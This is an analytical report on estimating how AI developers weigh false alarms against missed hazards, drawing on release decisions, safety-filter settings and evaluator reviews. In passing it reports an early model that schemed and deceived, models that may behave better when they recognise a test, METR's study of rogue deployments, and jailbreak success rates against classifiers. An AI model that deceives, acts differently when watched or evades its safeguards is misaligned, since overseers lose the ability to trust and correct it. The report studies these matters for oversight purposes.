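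The J-test was less reliable at detecting forecasters who ignored a minor variable. In one set of simulations, which Hoss based on US data, unemployment depended strongly on economic growth and weakly on inflation. With the simplest weighting of the moment conditions, the test nearly always caught forecasters who ignored growth, but it caught fewer than half of those who ignored inflation, even in larger samples. In small samples, it rejected forecasters who ignored inflation hardly more often than it would reject rational ones. A safety team that neglected a weak but useful warning sign could therefore easily pass the test.

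The J-test can also give the wrong result if the analyst assumes the wrong kind of loss function. Naghi showed this with simulated forecasters whose true loss function was outside the family that Elliott and colleagues proposed.

The main limitation for AI is that these simulations stop at α = 0.8, which corresponds to k = 4. Under linear loss, 50 forecasts at that α would typically give a 95% interval for k of about 2.2 to 10, and 100 forecasts would give about 2.6 to 7.2. A forecaster with k = 99 has α = 0.99 and should forecast too low only once in 100 attempts. There is a 61% chance that all 50 of its forecasts will be too high, in which case the estimate of α is 1 and the estimate of k is infinite. With 100 forecasts, the chance is still 37%.

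A developer could collect 50 forecasts fairly quickly by predicting ten test scores for each of five models. But the ten errors for one model would probably be related, since a model that is unexpectedly good at programming is likely to be unexpectedly good at hacking too.

### Related releases

Release decisions are related in a similar way, although the sample-size theorem assumes that they are independent. Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5 resists malicious attacks and applied the results "by extension" to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also released Fable 5 with a safeguard that passes queries on some topics to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the company was too optimistic about Opus 4.8, it was probably too optimistic about Fable 5 as well. In its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic largely compared the model with Sonnet 4.6 and other recent models.

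A second decision at the same probability of hazard doesn't tighten the bound on k. If models came in families of four, and the developer gave all four the same probability of hazard, the 185 independent decisions would require 185 families, or 740 models.

The theorem also assumes that a developer's models all come from the same distribution of risk. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. As models become more capable, developers may face more decisions near their thresholds. That would make recent decisions more informative, but an observer couldn't use the older ones to work out how often hard cases arise.

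### A threshold that changes

The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts show how averaging over a change in preferences can mislead an analyst. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, found that the Federal Reserve underpredicted inflation before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and overpredicted it afterwards. An earlier study using data up to 1991 had concluded that the forecasts were unbiased, because the errors from the two periods nearly cancelled out.

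Estimating the loss function separately for each period, Capistrán Carmona found that the Federal Reserve weighted underpredicting inflation about a third as heavily as overpredicting it before Volcker (α = 0.25) and four times as heavily from Volcker onwards (α = 0.8). A pooled estimate to which both periods contributed equally would put α at about 0.53, and the Federal Reserve would appear to weight the two errors almost equally. Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2017) note in *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and Federal Reserve Forecasts* that such studies treat the forecasts of each variable in isolation, as if policymakers valued them independently. An AI developer might likewise be less willing to accept a risk of cyberattacks if it was already accepting a high risk of something else.

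Combining a developer's release decisions can give a wrong estimate if its threshold changed between them. Suppose a developer holds back any model whose probability of being hazardous is above 5%, then lowers that threshold to 1% after a serious incident. This raises k, the number of false alarms it considers as bad as one missed hazard, from 19 to 99. It released a model at 3% before the incident and holds one back at 2% afterwards. No constant k fits both decisions, because k would have to be below 32 and above 49. Averaging the two thresholds gives 3%, or k = 32, which doesn't match how the developer weighed the two errors either before or after the incident.

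An observer who knows when the threshold changed can split the record at that date, but each part then contains fewer decisions. Otherwise, the observer has to estimate the date too, which is risky with only a dozen decisions because assuming a change of threshold wherever two decisions conflict can make any record look consistent.

### Pooling developers

Combining several developers would lengthen the record. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, US organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 35. At that rate, the two countries would produce 185 releases in about two years, which could be pooled if all the developers shared one threshold and made their decisions independently. But we have no good reason to think that OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek all have the same k.

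A hierarchical model is a compromise between treating developers as identical and treating them as unrelated. It assumes that each developer has its own k and that these values come from a common distribution. The analyst estimates the distribution and the individual values together. The fewer decisions a developer has made, the further its estimate moves from the value its own record suggests toward the group average.

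Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used such a model to study 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments in North Carolina. They assumed that an officer searches a car if the probability of finding contraband exceeds a threshold, which can vary with the driver's race and the department. Four racial groups and 100 departments make 400 combinations, each with three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk and the spread of the risk. For each combination, the data provide only the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that found something, so the researchers had 800 numbers from which to estimate 1,200 unknowns.

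They solved this problem by assuming that average risk and spread each combine a race effect and a department effect, which reduced the unknowns to 606. They also assumed that the departments' thresholds for each racial group came from a common distribution, so that estimates for departments with few stops could draw on data from the others. The average threshold was 15% for white drivers (95% interval 14% to 16%) and 7% for black drivers (3% to 10%). In terms of k, officers acted as if missing contraband was about six times as bad as a needless search when the driver was white, and about 13 times as bad when the driver was black. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) calls the approach a leading method for detecting unequal treatment in policing data.

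An AI version would use the share of models each developer held back and the share of released models that did serious harm, so the observer wouldn't need to know the developer's belief about each model. But the police departments averaged 45,000 stops each, while the six AI developers average two usable decisions each. Simoiu and colleagues found that their results were fairly stable when thresholds varied at random between stops, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points. An AI developer's threshold may be below 5%, in which case variation of that size would be larger than the threshold itself.

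With so little data, the result depends mainly on how similar the analyst thinks the developers are. In an invented example, one developer's own record suggests k = 10, with a typical error of a factor of four. The average for all developers is k = 50. On a logarithmic scale, the weight on the developer's own record is

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the typical error in the developer's own estimate, and τ is the typical difference between developers. If developers typically differ by a factor of two, w is 0.2, the pooled estimate is k = 36, and the typical error falls from a factor of four to a factor of 1.9. If they typically differ by a factor of ten, w is 0.73, the pooled estimate is k = 15, and the typical error falls only to a factor of 3.3. Two decisions from each of six developers are too few to show which case is closer to the truth, so the analyst would largely have to assume a value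 for τ.

The common distribution also implies that, before seeing any decisions, the analyst has no reason to expect one developer to weigh false alarms more heavily against missed hazards than another does. This is doubtful, because a company that sells access to its models loses revenue whenever it holds one back, while a company that gives its models away may lose much less. The analyst could allow for such differences, but each adjustment adds another quantity to estimate from the same dozen decisions. For xAI, which has no usable decisions, the estimate would be its competitors' average.

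### An estimate from five decisions

The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding about OpenAI. The company did make these five decisions in 2026, but all the probabilities are invented. Each range runs from half the central value to double it. For now, we assume that k was constant and that each time the company could only release the model or cancel it.

| Decision | Assumed probability of hazard | Bound at the central value | Bound that holds for the whole range |
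|---|---|---|---|
| Slow GPT-6 Astra (August) | 6% (3% to 12%) | k above 15.7 | k above 7.3 |
| Release GPT-6 Astra with safeguards (September) | 1% (0.5% to 2%) | k below 99 | k below 199 |
| Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | 10% (5% to 20%) | k above 9 | k above 4 |
| Release GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | 3% (1.5% to 6%) | k below 32.3 | k below 65.7 |
| Release GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards (November) | 2% (1% to 4%) | k below 49 | k below 99 |

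The value of k must satisfy all five bounds. At the central values, the highest lower bound is 15.7 and the lowest upper bound is 32.3, so k is between about 16 and 32 and the threshold is between 3% and 6%. These two bounds come from the decisions to slow GPT-6 Astra and to release GPT-6.1 Sol, so removing the other three decisions would not change the result.

If the observer knows only the range each probability was in, k could be anywhere from 7.3 to 65.7, based on the same two decisions.

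#### When the decisions conflict

Some combinations of beliefs within the assumed ranges don't fit any value of k, such as slowing GPT-6 Astra at a belief of 3% and releasing GPT-6.1 Sol at a belief of 6%.

An observer might treat one of the decisions as a mistake and drop it. With the other three at their central values, dropping the GPT-6 Astra slowdown gives a k between 9 and 16, while dropping the release of GPT-6.1 Sol gives a k between 32 and 49. These ranges don't overlap, so the estimate depends on which decision the observer drops.

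Alternatively, k may have differed between the models. OpenAI might have expected a failure of Sol, the smaller model, to do less damage, which would justify a higher threshold. We can't tell from the five decisions whether k differed or one of them was a mistake.

#### Other assumptions

The observer's estimates may also all be wrong in the same direction. If OpenAI thought the odds of hazard were ten times lower than the central values in every case, k would be between 157 and 323, and if it thought they were ten times higher, k would be between 1.6 and 3.2.

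Treating the choices as release or cancellation also matters. Suppose OpenAI was really choosing each time between releasing the model immediately and delaying it for safety work. The delay would cost a tenth as much as cancelling a safe model and would remove five-sixths of the risk, as the invented fall from 6% to 1% for GPT-6 Astra implies. Delay is then cheaper when

0.1F + (q/6)M < qM

Rearranging gives k > 0.12/q. Slowing GPT-6 Astra at 6% now implies only that k is above 2, and releasing GPT-6.1 Sol at 3% implies that k is below 4.

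| Assumption | Range of k |
|---|---|
| Central values, release or cancel | 16 to 32 |
| Each probability between half and double its central value | 7.3 to 66 |
| All odds ten times lower | 157 to 323 |
| All odds ten times higher | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra slowed at 3%, GPT-6.1 Sol released at 6% | None fits |
| Central values, release or short delay | 2 to 4 |

Most of these ranges look quite precise on their own, but the disagreement between them better shows how little five decisions reveal when a developer's beliefs and alternatives are unknown.

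### Records that would narrow the range most

A developer could make this estimate much more informative by disclosing a few internal records. In rough order of value, these are:

- **The probability of serious harm that decision-makers used, with its date.** If OpenAI's records confirmed the central values above, the range of 7.3 to 66 would shrink to 16 to 32. They would also rule out the possibility that all the assumed odds were ten times too high or too low.
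- **The alternatives they considered.** The expected cost of each option, and how much risk it would remove, would show whether 16 to 32 or 2 to 4 was the right range.
- **Close decisions.** One more decision about a model at 4% would narrow 16 to 32 to either 16 to 24 or 24 to 32.
- **Changes in the rules or in who applied them.** With these dates, an observer could separate a real change in k from an inconsistent decision.
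- **A complete list of decisions, including cancelled projects and routine launches.** This would show how often the developer faces hard cases, and therefore how many more years of decisions a useful estimate would take.

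## Inferring the cost ratio from the settings of safety filters

A safety filter is a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, that checks what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. Like a release decision, it can miss a hazard, by letting a dangerous request through, or raise a false alarm, by blocking a harmless one. The public record contains only about a dozen usable release decisions, while the filter on a popular model handles millions of requests. A reviewer can also read a blocked request and judge whether it was harmful, but nobody can observe what a withheld model would have done.

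The classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off score above which the filter blocks a request. Millions of requests therefore reflect only one decision by the developer. But this decision is more informative than a release decision, because the developer can move the cut-off by any small amount. If the developer has chosen the best cut-off, an observer can calculate a single value of k instead of a bound.

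Anthropic treats the cut-off as a deliberate choice. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### The trade-off curve

Lowering the cut-off makes a filter catch more harmful requests and block more harmless ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful requests caught, c, against the share of harmless requests blocked, w, for every possible cut-off. It runs from the bottom left, where the filter blocks nothing, to the top right, where it blocks everything. With a good classifier, the curve rises steeply at first, because the highest-scoring requests are mostly harmful, and then flattens.

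Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, M the cost of letting one harmful request through, F the cost of blocking one harmless request, and k the ratio M/F.

1. Lowering the cut-off slightly raises the catch rate by Δc and the wrongful-refusal rate by Δw.
2. Per request, this saves πΔc·M and costs (1 − π)Δw·F.
3. At the best cut-off, a small change brings no gain, so πΔc·M = (1 − π)Δw·F.
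4. Dividing both sides by πΔw·M gives the slope of the curve at that point: Δc/Δw = (1/k)·(1 − π)/π.

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful and that the slope at the chosen cut-off is 50. Then (1 − π)/π is 99,999, and k is 99,999/50, or about 2,000. At that rate, ten million requests include 100 harmful ones. Blocking another 0.01% of the harmless requests, or 1,000, would raise the catch rate by 0.5 percentage points, or half a harmful request. The developer has therefore lowered the cut-off until stopping one more harmful request means blocking 2,000 more harmless ones. A request that scores exactly at the cut-off has a 1 in 2,001 chance of being harmful, which matches the threshold 1/(1 + k).

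### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are trained using a written set of rules about what to block. In Anthropic's automated tests, attempts to trick a Claude model into giving harmful answers succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The company found no statistically significant rise in refusals on ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the refusal rate of this first system as 0.38%.

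If the filters caused all of those refusals, they raised the catch rate by 81.6 percentage points and the wrongful refusal rate by 0.38 points, an average slope of about 215. With π at 1 in 100,000, adding the filters was worthwhile only if k was above 99,999/215, or about 470. The slope at the cut-off should be lower than this average, which would make k higher.

That calculation leaves out the cost of running the filters, which added 23% to the computing needed. Suppose that answering a request costs one cent of computing and that a wrongful refusal costs the company ten cents. The extra 0.23 cents per request raises the minimum k from about 470 to about 3,300. For the successor system, Anthropic puts the extra computing at only about 1%, which would raise the minimum by about 120. Running costs mostly affect whether a developer uses a filter at all. They matter less for the choice of cut-off,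 because the classifier has to score every request wherever the cut-off is.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the filter (previous generation = 100) |
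|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer alongside the request | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade, which sends only suspicious exchanges to a costlier classifier | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier moved the whole curve, making fewer errors of both kinds than the previous generation. Any developer would prefer that, so we can't infer k from the improvement. The final system refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade and had fewer vulnerabilities, which looks more like a choice to accept false alarms for the sake of safety. But it also used a different classifier, and its vulnerability rate is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts, so its true rate could easily be higher than the cascade's. The number of vulnerabilities per attempt also can't go into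 the formula, because it isn't a catch rate.

The inference is also difficult because Cunningham and colleagues set several of the cut-offs so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. A developer that fixes its false-alarm rate isn't minimising expected cost, and the k inferred from its filter will change whenever the classifier improves. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. At a wrongful-refusal rate of 0.1%, a classifier that catches 82% of harmful requests has a slope of 78, and one that catches 97% has a slope of 19. With π at 1 in 100,000, the inferred k would rise from about 1,300 to about 5,200 even though the developer's false-alarm rate hadn't changed. The k implied by the drug approval standard depended on trial size for much the same reason.

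### GPT-6 Astra's safeguards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lets readers compare the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on biology. SecureBio tested the models with their safeguards on, while OpenAI's own tests measured only the refusals it had trained into each model.

| Test | Harmful requests stopped, Sol to Astra | Harmless requests refused, Sol to Astra | Slope between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
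| SecureBio | 66.2% to 82.9% | 1.0% to 4.7% | 4.5 |
| OpenAI, severe risk | 94.3% to 99.8% | 1.1% to 2.2% | 5.0 |
| OpenAI, dual use | 91.1% to 97.0% | 1.1% to 2.2% | 5.4 |

If both models were on the same curve, accepting this exchange would imply that k was above roughly 20,000 with π at 1 in 100,000, or above 200 with π at 1 in 1,000. But OpenAI had retrained the model in the meantime, so at least part of the change came from moving to a different curve. OpenAI reports that, on its broader safety tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

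OpenAI shows how much legitimate cybersecurity work its settings prevent. Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of defensive tasks that required writing a demonstration of an attack. With Daybreak Blue, a looser setting for vetted users, it completed 92%. Since the model is the same, almost all of the difference must come from the safeguards.

OpenAI could apply the same k to every group and still arrive at both this difference and Astra's stricter setting for high-risk users. With k at 2,000, the best slope is about 0.5 if one request in 1,000 is harmful, 50 if one in 100,000 is, and 500 if one in a million is. A developer with a constant k should therefore be lenient with vetted users and strict with suspicious ones. An observer who knew the slope and π for each group could use the formula to check whether k is the same for all of them. A large disagreement would show that k varied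 or that the developer had set some of the cut-offs badly.

### Four settings for one family of models

Anthropic has adjusted the filters on Fable 5 and its successor several times, which might seem to offer the before-and-after comparisons the method needs.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, one outside tester found that it complied with none of the tester's single-turn harmful cyber requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the filters passed the user to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper bound on the rate of wrongful ones.

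Later that month, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks a newly reported way around the filters in over 99% of cases, and said the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. The US government had imposed export controls on the model because of the report, and Anthropic had suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's tests showed that much weaker models could do what the report described. The stricter setting may therefore partly reflect the need to get the model back on sale.

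Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. It gives no catch rate and says only that the new filter still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research. Because Anthropic both improved the classifier and moved the boundary, an observer can't separate the two effects.

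Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the safety margin in cybersecurity is wider because the model is better at hacking. The formula predicts a wider margin if a missed harmful request does more damage when the model is more capable, since that raises k. But the card says the filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so a wider margin needn't mean more wrongful refusals.

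A company can also soon regret the setting it chose. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" on a Fable 5 safeguard against helping to develop frontier language models, and decided to make its interventions visible to users.

### What one published point can show

When a developer publishes only one catch rate and one wrongful-refusal rate, an observer can still bound the slope at that point by assuming that the curve flattens steadily. The slope is then no steeper than a line from the bottom left corner to the point, and no flatter than a line from the point to the top right corner. For Astra's SecureBio result, the upper limit is 82.9/4.7, or 17.6, and the lower limit is 17.1/95.3, or 0.18. If π is 1 in 100,000, k could be anywhere from about 5,700 to 560,000.

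Even that range holds only if the test requests resemble real traffic, because wrongful-refusal rates depend heavily on what people ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first constitutional classifiers wrongly refused 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26.05% of those in a harder one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered. Neither result is representative of a service where most people ask about other subjects.

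Developers rarely disclose π, and measuring it takes a lot of work. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of a million would contain about ten harmful ones. If reviewers found exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 5 to 18 per million. At a slope of 50, that would put k between roughly 1,100 and 4,200, even if the reviewers classified every request correctly.

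Inferring the cost ratio would also require a consistent definition of what counts as harmful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It blocks a large fraction of the "low-risk dual use" category as part of its safety margin. Counting those requests as harmless raises the wrongful-refusal rate, while counting them as harmful raises π, the share of requests that are harmful, and lowers the average cost of a miss.

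### Whether a filter's k applies to releases

Wrongly refusing a request does far less harm than needlessly delaying a model's release. When Fable 5's biology filter blocks a request, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, answers it, so the user loses only the difference in quality. A single harmful request that the filter misses also does much less harm on average than releasing a hazardous model, because most such requests probably lead to nothing.

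An observer could convert one k into the other by putting values on these differences. If a filter's k is 2,000 and a wrongful refusal costs ten cents, the developer acts as if each missed request costs $200. If one missed request in a million leads to a serious incident, the implied cost of an incident is $200 million. For a developer that would lose $50 million by needlessly withholding the model, the k for release would then be 4, taking both figures as net costs. If only one missed request in 100 million leads to an incident, the implied cost is $20 billion and the k for release is 400. The same filter setting is therefore consistent with very different values of k for release.

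The conversion also assumes that every missed request does the same harm. OpenAI expects that somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so one answer that slips through may do no damage while the fiftieth does a great deal. The staff who tune a filter may also weigh false alarms and misses differently from the executives who approve a launch. Changes in a filter's k are probably more informative than its level. If the other values stayed the same, a doubling of the filter's k would imply that the k for release had doubled too.

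In late 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were, in Amodei's words as quoted by Johnson, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". His statement doesn't include the standard or the classifiers' error rates. But a developer can always catch more harmful requests by lowering the cut-off, in the extreme by blocking everything. So Anthropic presumably couldn't reach the protection it wanted without refusing more legitimate requests than it was willing to.

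In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by "weeks or months". Together the two choices could bound M/D, where M is now the cost of a missed hazard at release and D the cost of a delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that the broad filter's cost was 0.2D each time, and that the remaining probability of serious harm was 0.5% in June and 2% in the autumn. Launching in June implies that 0.005M + 0.2D was less than D, so M was below 160D. Pausing in the autumn implies that 0.02M + 0.2D was more than D, so M was above 40D. These bounds assume that a delay would have removed the risk and that M/D was the same both times. They don't show how Anthropic weighs one missed request against one wrongful refusal.

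### What a developer would have to publish

To let others measure the slope, a developer would have to publish the catch rate and wrongful-refusal rate of the same classifier at two or more neighbouring cut-offs, using the same sample of real traffic. It could collect these rates without blocking anyone. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of live traffic in a "shadow deployment", and a developer could apply several cut-offs to the scores from such a trial.

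The developer would also need to publish its definition of harmful and an estimate of π from a random sample that included requests the filter let through. An observer would need to know whether the developer chose the cut-off by weighing the two errors against each other or by setting a limit on one of them. To compare the result with release decisions, the observer would also need a rough cost for a wrongful refusal and an estimate of how often a harmful request that the filter misses leads to serious harm.

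Some of this could help attackers, and OpenAI already leaves details out of its public account of Astra's safeguards for that reason. An outside evaluator with access to the company's data could calculate k and publish only the result, with its margin of error.

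## Evaluators' warnings, ratings and forecasts

Outside evaluators test AI models and publish findings, ratings or advice, but the developer decides whether to release the model. If a mistaken warning leads to a delay, the developer loses revenue. The evaluator mostly risks its reputation, because it looks alarmist after warning about a harmless model and negligent after clearing a dangerous one. Each evaluator therefore weighs false alarms against missed hazards in its own way, and readers can't infer the developer's weighting from the evaluator's record.

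### Warnings, clearances and what followed

One of the clearest warnings came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In spring 2025 it advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic worked on the problem and released a later version that May. If Apollo put the probability of serious harm at 5%, its warning implies that Apollo's k was above 19. Nobody can say whether the warning was a false alarm, because Anthropic never released the version Apollo tested.

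Government testers have tended to avoid verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute has said it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe. In November 2024, the institute and its US counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. Publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. But neither institute said whether Anthropic should have held the model back, so there is no decision from which to infer k.

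METR has come closer to giving verdicts. It reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Claude models, first in a 2025 pilot and again in March 2026. For the pilot, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted copy of the report, an internal team's review of it and sample data from alignment tests. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, an AI-written summary of both reviews, reports that METR generally agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Among other reservations, METR noted that the models might have recognised tests and behaved better during them, and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

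These reviews led to revised documents but did not delay models. METR (2026) assessed the February 11 version of the sabotage report and then a revised version from March 3. Its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research also exists in two versions, because METR expected Anthropic to update the public report. In that review, METR said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating. This criticism does not amount to a warning, because an evaluator can find an argument weak and still think that the model is almost certainly safe.

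A single assessment can also contain both a warning and a clearance. In spring 2026 METR examined whether AI models could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, operating there without permission. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin (2026) describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude. In another posting of the same episode, Wiblin (2026) adds that the models were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet. An observer should probably make two entries, a clearance for the models of the time and a warning about their successors.

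METR published its most prominent number in November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, summarised the assessment in a letter to a parliamentary committee. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next model, but it cited security and alignment, so METR's finding may not have influenced the delay.

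| Output | Kind of evidence | Method it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's advice on the early Claude Opus 4 | Warning | Threshold method, if Apollo disclosed its probability |
| METR's agreement that sabotage risk was low | Clearance | Threshold method, if METR disclosed its probability |
| METR's criticism of the "very low" rating | Judgement about an argument | Neither |
| Joint government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Test results | Neither |
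| METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress | Measurement | Forecast-based method, if METR also predicted the next value |

METR's doubling describes the recent past, so an analyst could use it in the forecast-based estimator only if METR also predicted the rate for, say, the following six months. Ideally someone else would later measure the actual rate, so that METR wouldn't be judging its own forecast.

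### Access, reputation and money

An evaluator that angers a developer may lose access to that developer's models. Suppose an evaluator loses 1 unit of credibility when it gives a false warning and 50 when it misses a hazard. It should warn whenever the probability of hazard is above 1/51, or about 2%. Now suppose it also loses 4 units whenever it warns, because warnings strain relations with the developer. The net loss from a false alarm rises to 5 and the net loss from a missed hazard falls to 46, so their ratio, k, falls from 50 to 9.2 and the threshold rises to almost 10%. The evaluator would now stay silent about a model with a 5% chance of causing serious harm, although its staff care about that harm as much as before.

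METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges some compromises. METR gave companies the option of a silent exit, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving them out may simply be good practice, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a reluctance to offend. The silent exit could also distort the record, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to use it.

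Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. However, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, so its ties haven't stopped it from disagreeing. They could still influence close cases, which would reveal the most about its k.

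Funding can make an evaluator more or less willing to warn. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement and investigating AI incidents. An organisation whose donors worry about AI may gain support by raising an alarm. If the evaluator in the example gained half a unit from each warning instead of losing 4, its k would be 101 and its threshold about 1%. A firm that the developer pays has a reason to warn less readily.

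### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and in November Amodei proposed that AI legislation include such evaluators. The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

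METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access and set out criteria for independence, including holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. Anthropic's fees may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but they could matter a great deal to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work.

Embedded evaluators could gather much of the information that outsiders lack. They can follow Anthropic's decisions about building and deploying its models, and they can talk directly to its staff. Before a launch meeting, they could therefore ask each decision-maker to estimate the probability of serious harm, then record what the company decided.

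Publishing the results would be harder. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. White declined to give the committee the missing information, saying it could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. If METR calculated k from confidential probabilities, outsiders would have the same difficulty checking its estimate.

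A government body with the power to order a pause would leave a more useful record. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence determine when a pause is warranted. The center would then make decisions itself, as the EPA does on pesticides, and could publish the risk estimates behind them.

### Asking AI models for beliefs and decisions

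AI models now do some evaluation. For example, Claude reviewed Anthropic's draft Risk Report. Researchers can give a model thousands of cases and ask for both its probabilities and its decisions, so they can test the threshold method much better than they could with a company's record.

Yamin and colleagues did this with medical diagnosis. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, the last at both a high and a minimal reasoning setting. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Each case described a patient and asked about one of four conditions:

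- structural heart disease, using hospital records
- diabetes or prediabetes, using a US health survey
- fever in children, using a probability model that clinicians had specified
- colic in crying infants, using another such model

In one conversation, the AI model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it reported whether it could make a decision and what it would choose if it had to. The researchers counted "can't decide" as deferral, the third action in their logit model.

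The paper plots the recovered cost ratios without listing them. The size of the changes in one robustness check suggests that the models typically treated a missed diagnosis as very roughly twice as bad as a false one, and a deferral as about a fifth as bad. In several settings the models almost always deferred, so the ratio for deferral was close to zero. Those choices contain little information about how the models weigh a missed diagnosis against a false one.

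### Stated and revealed ratios

When the researchers also asked the models directly for their cost ratios, every model gave a missed diagnosis a higher cost, relative to a false one, than its decisions implied. The table shows how often each model's decision was best, given the model's probability and a particular set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs inferred when the prompt included its own probability |
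|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The comparison somewhat favors the inferred costs, since the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. They also asked the models what the costs "should be", and a model could recommend one ratio while acting on another. Telling the models about a specific patient first improved the match for two of them, barely changed it for GPT-5 at high reasoning and made it worse for DeepSeek-R1. A developer's published threshold is also a statement of what its policy should be, so these results are a reason to check such statements against the developer's decisions.

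A high score doesn't always mean the estimate is informative. On the diabetes cases, GPT-5's decisions at minimal reasoning matched the inferred weighting of errors 98.6% of the time but never matched its stated weighting. If a model gives nearly the same answer to every case, any weighting that favours that answer will score well.

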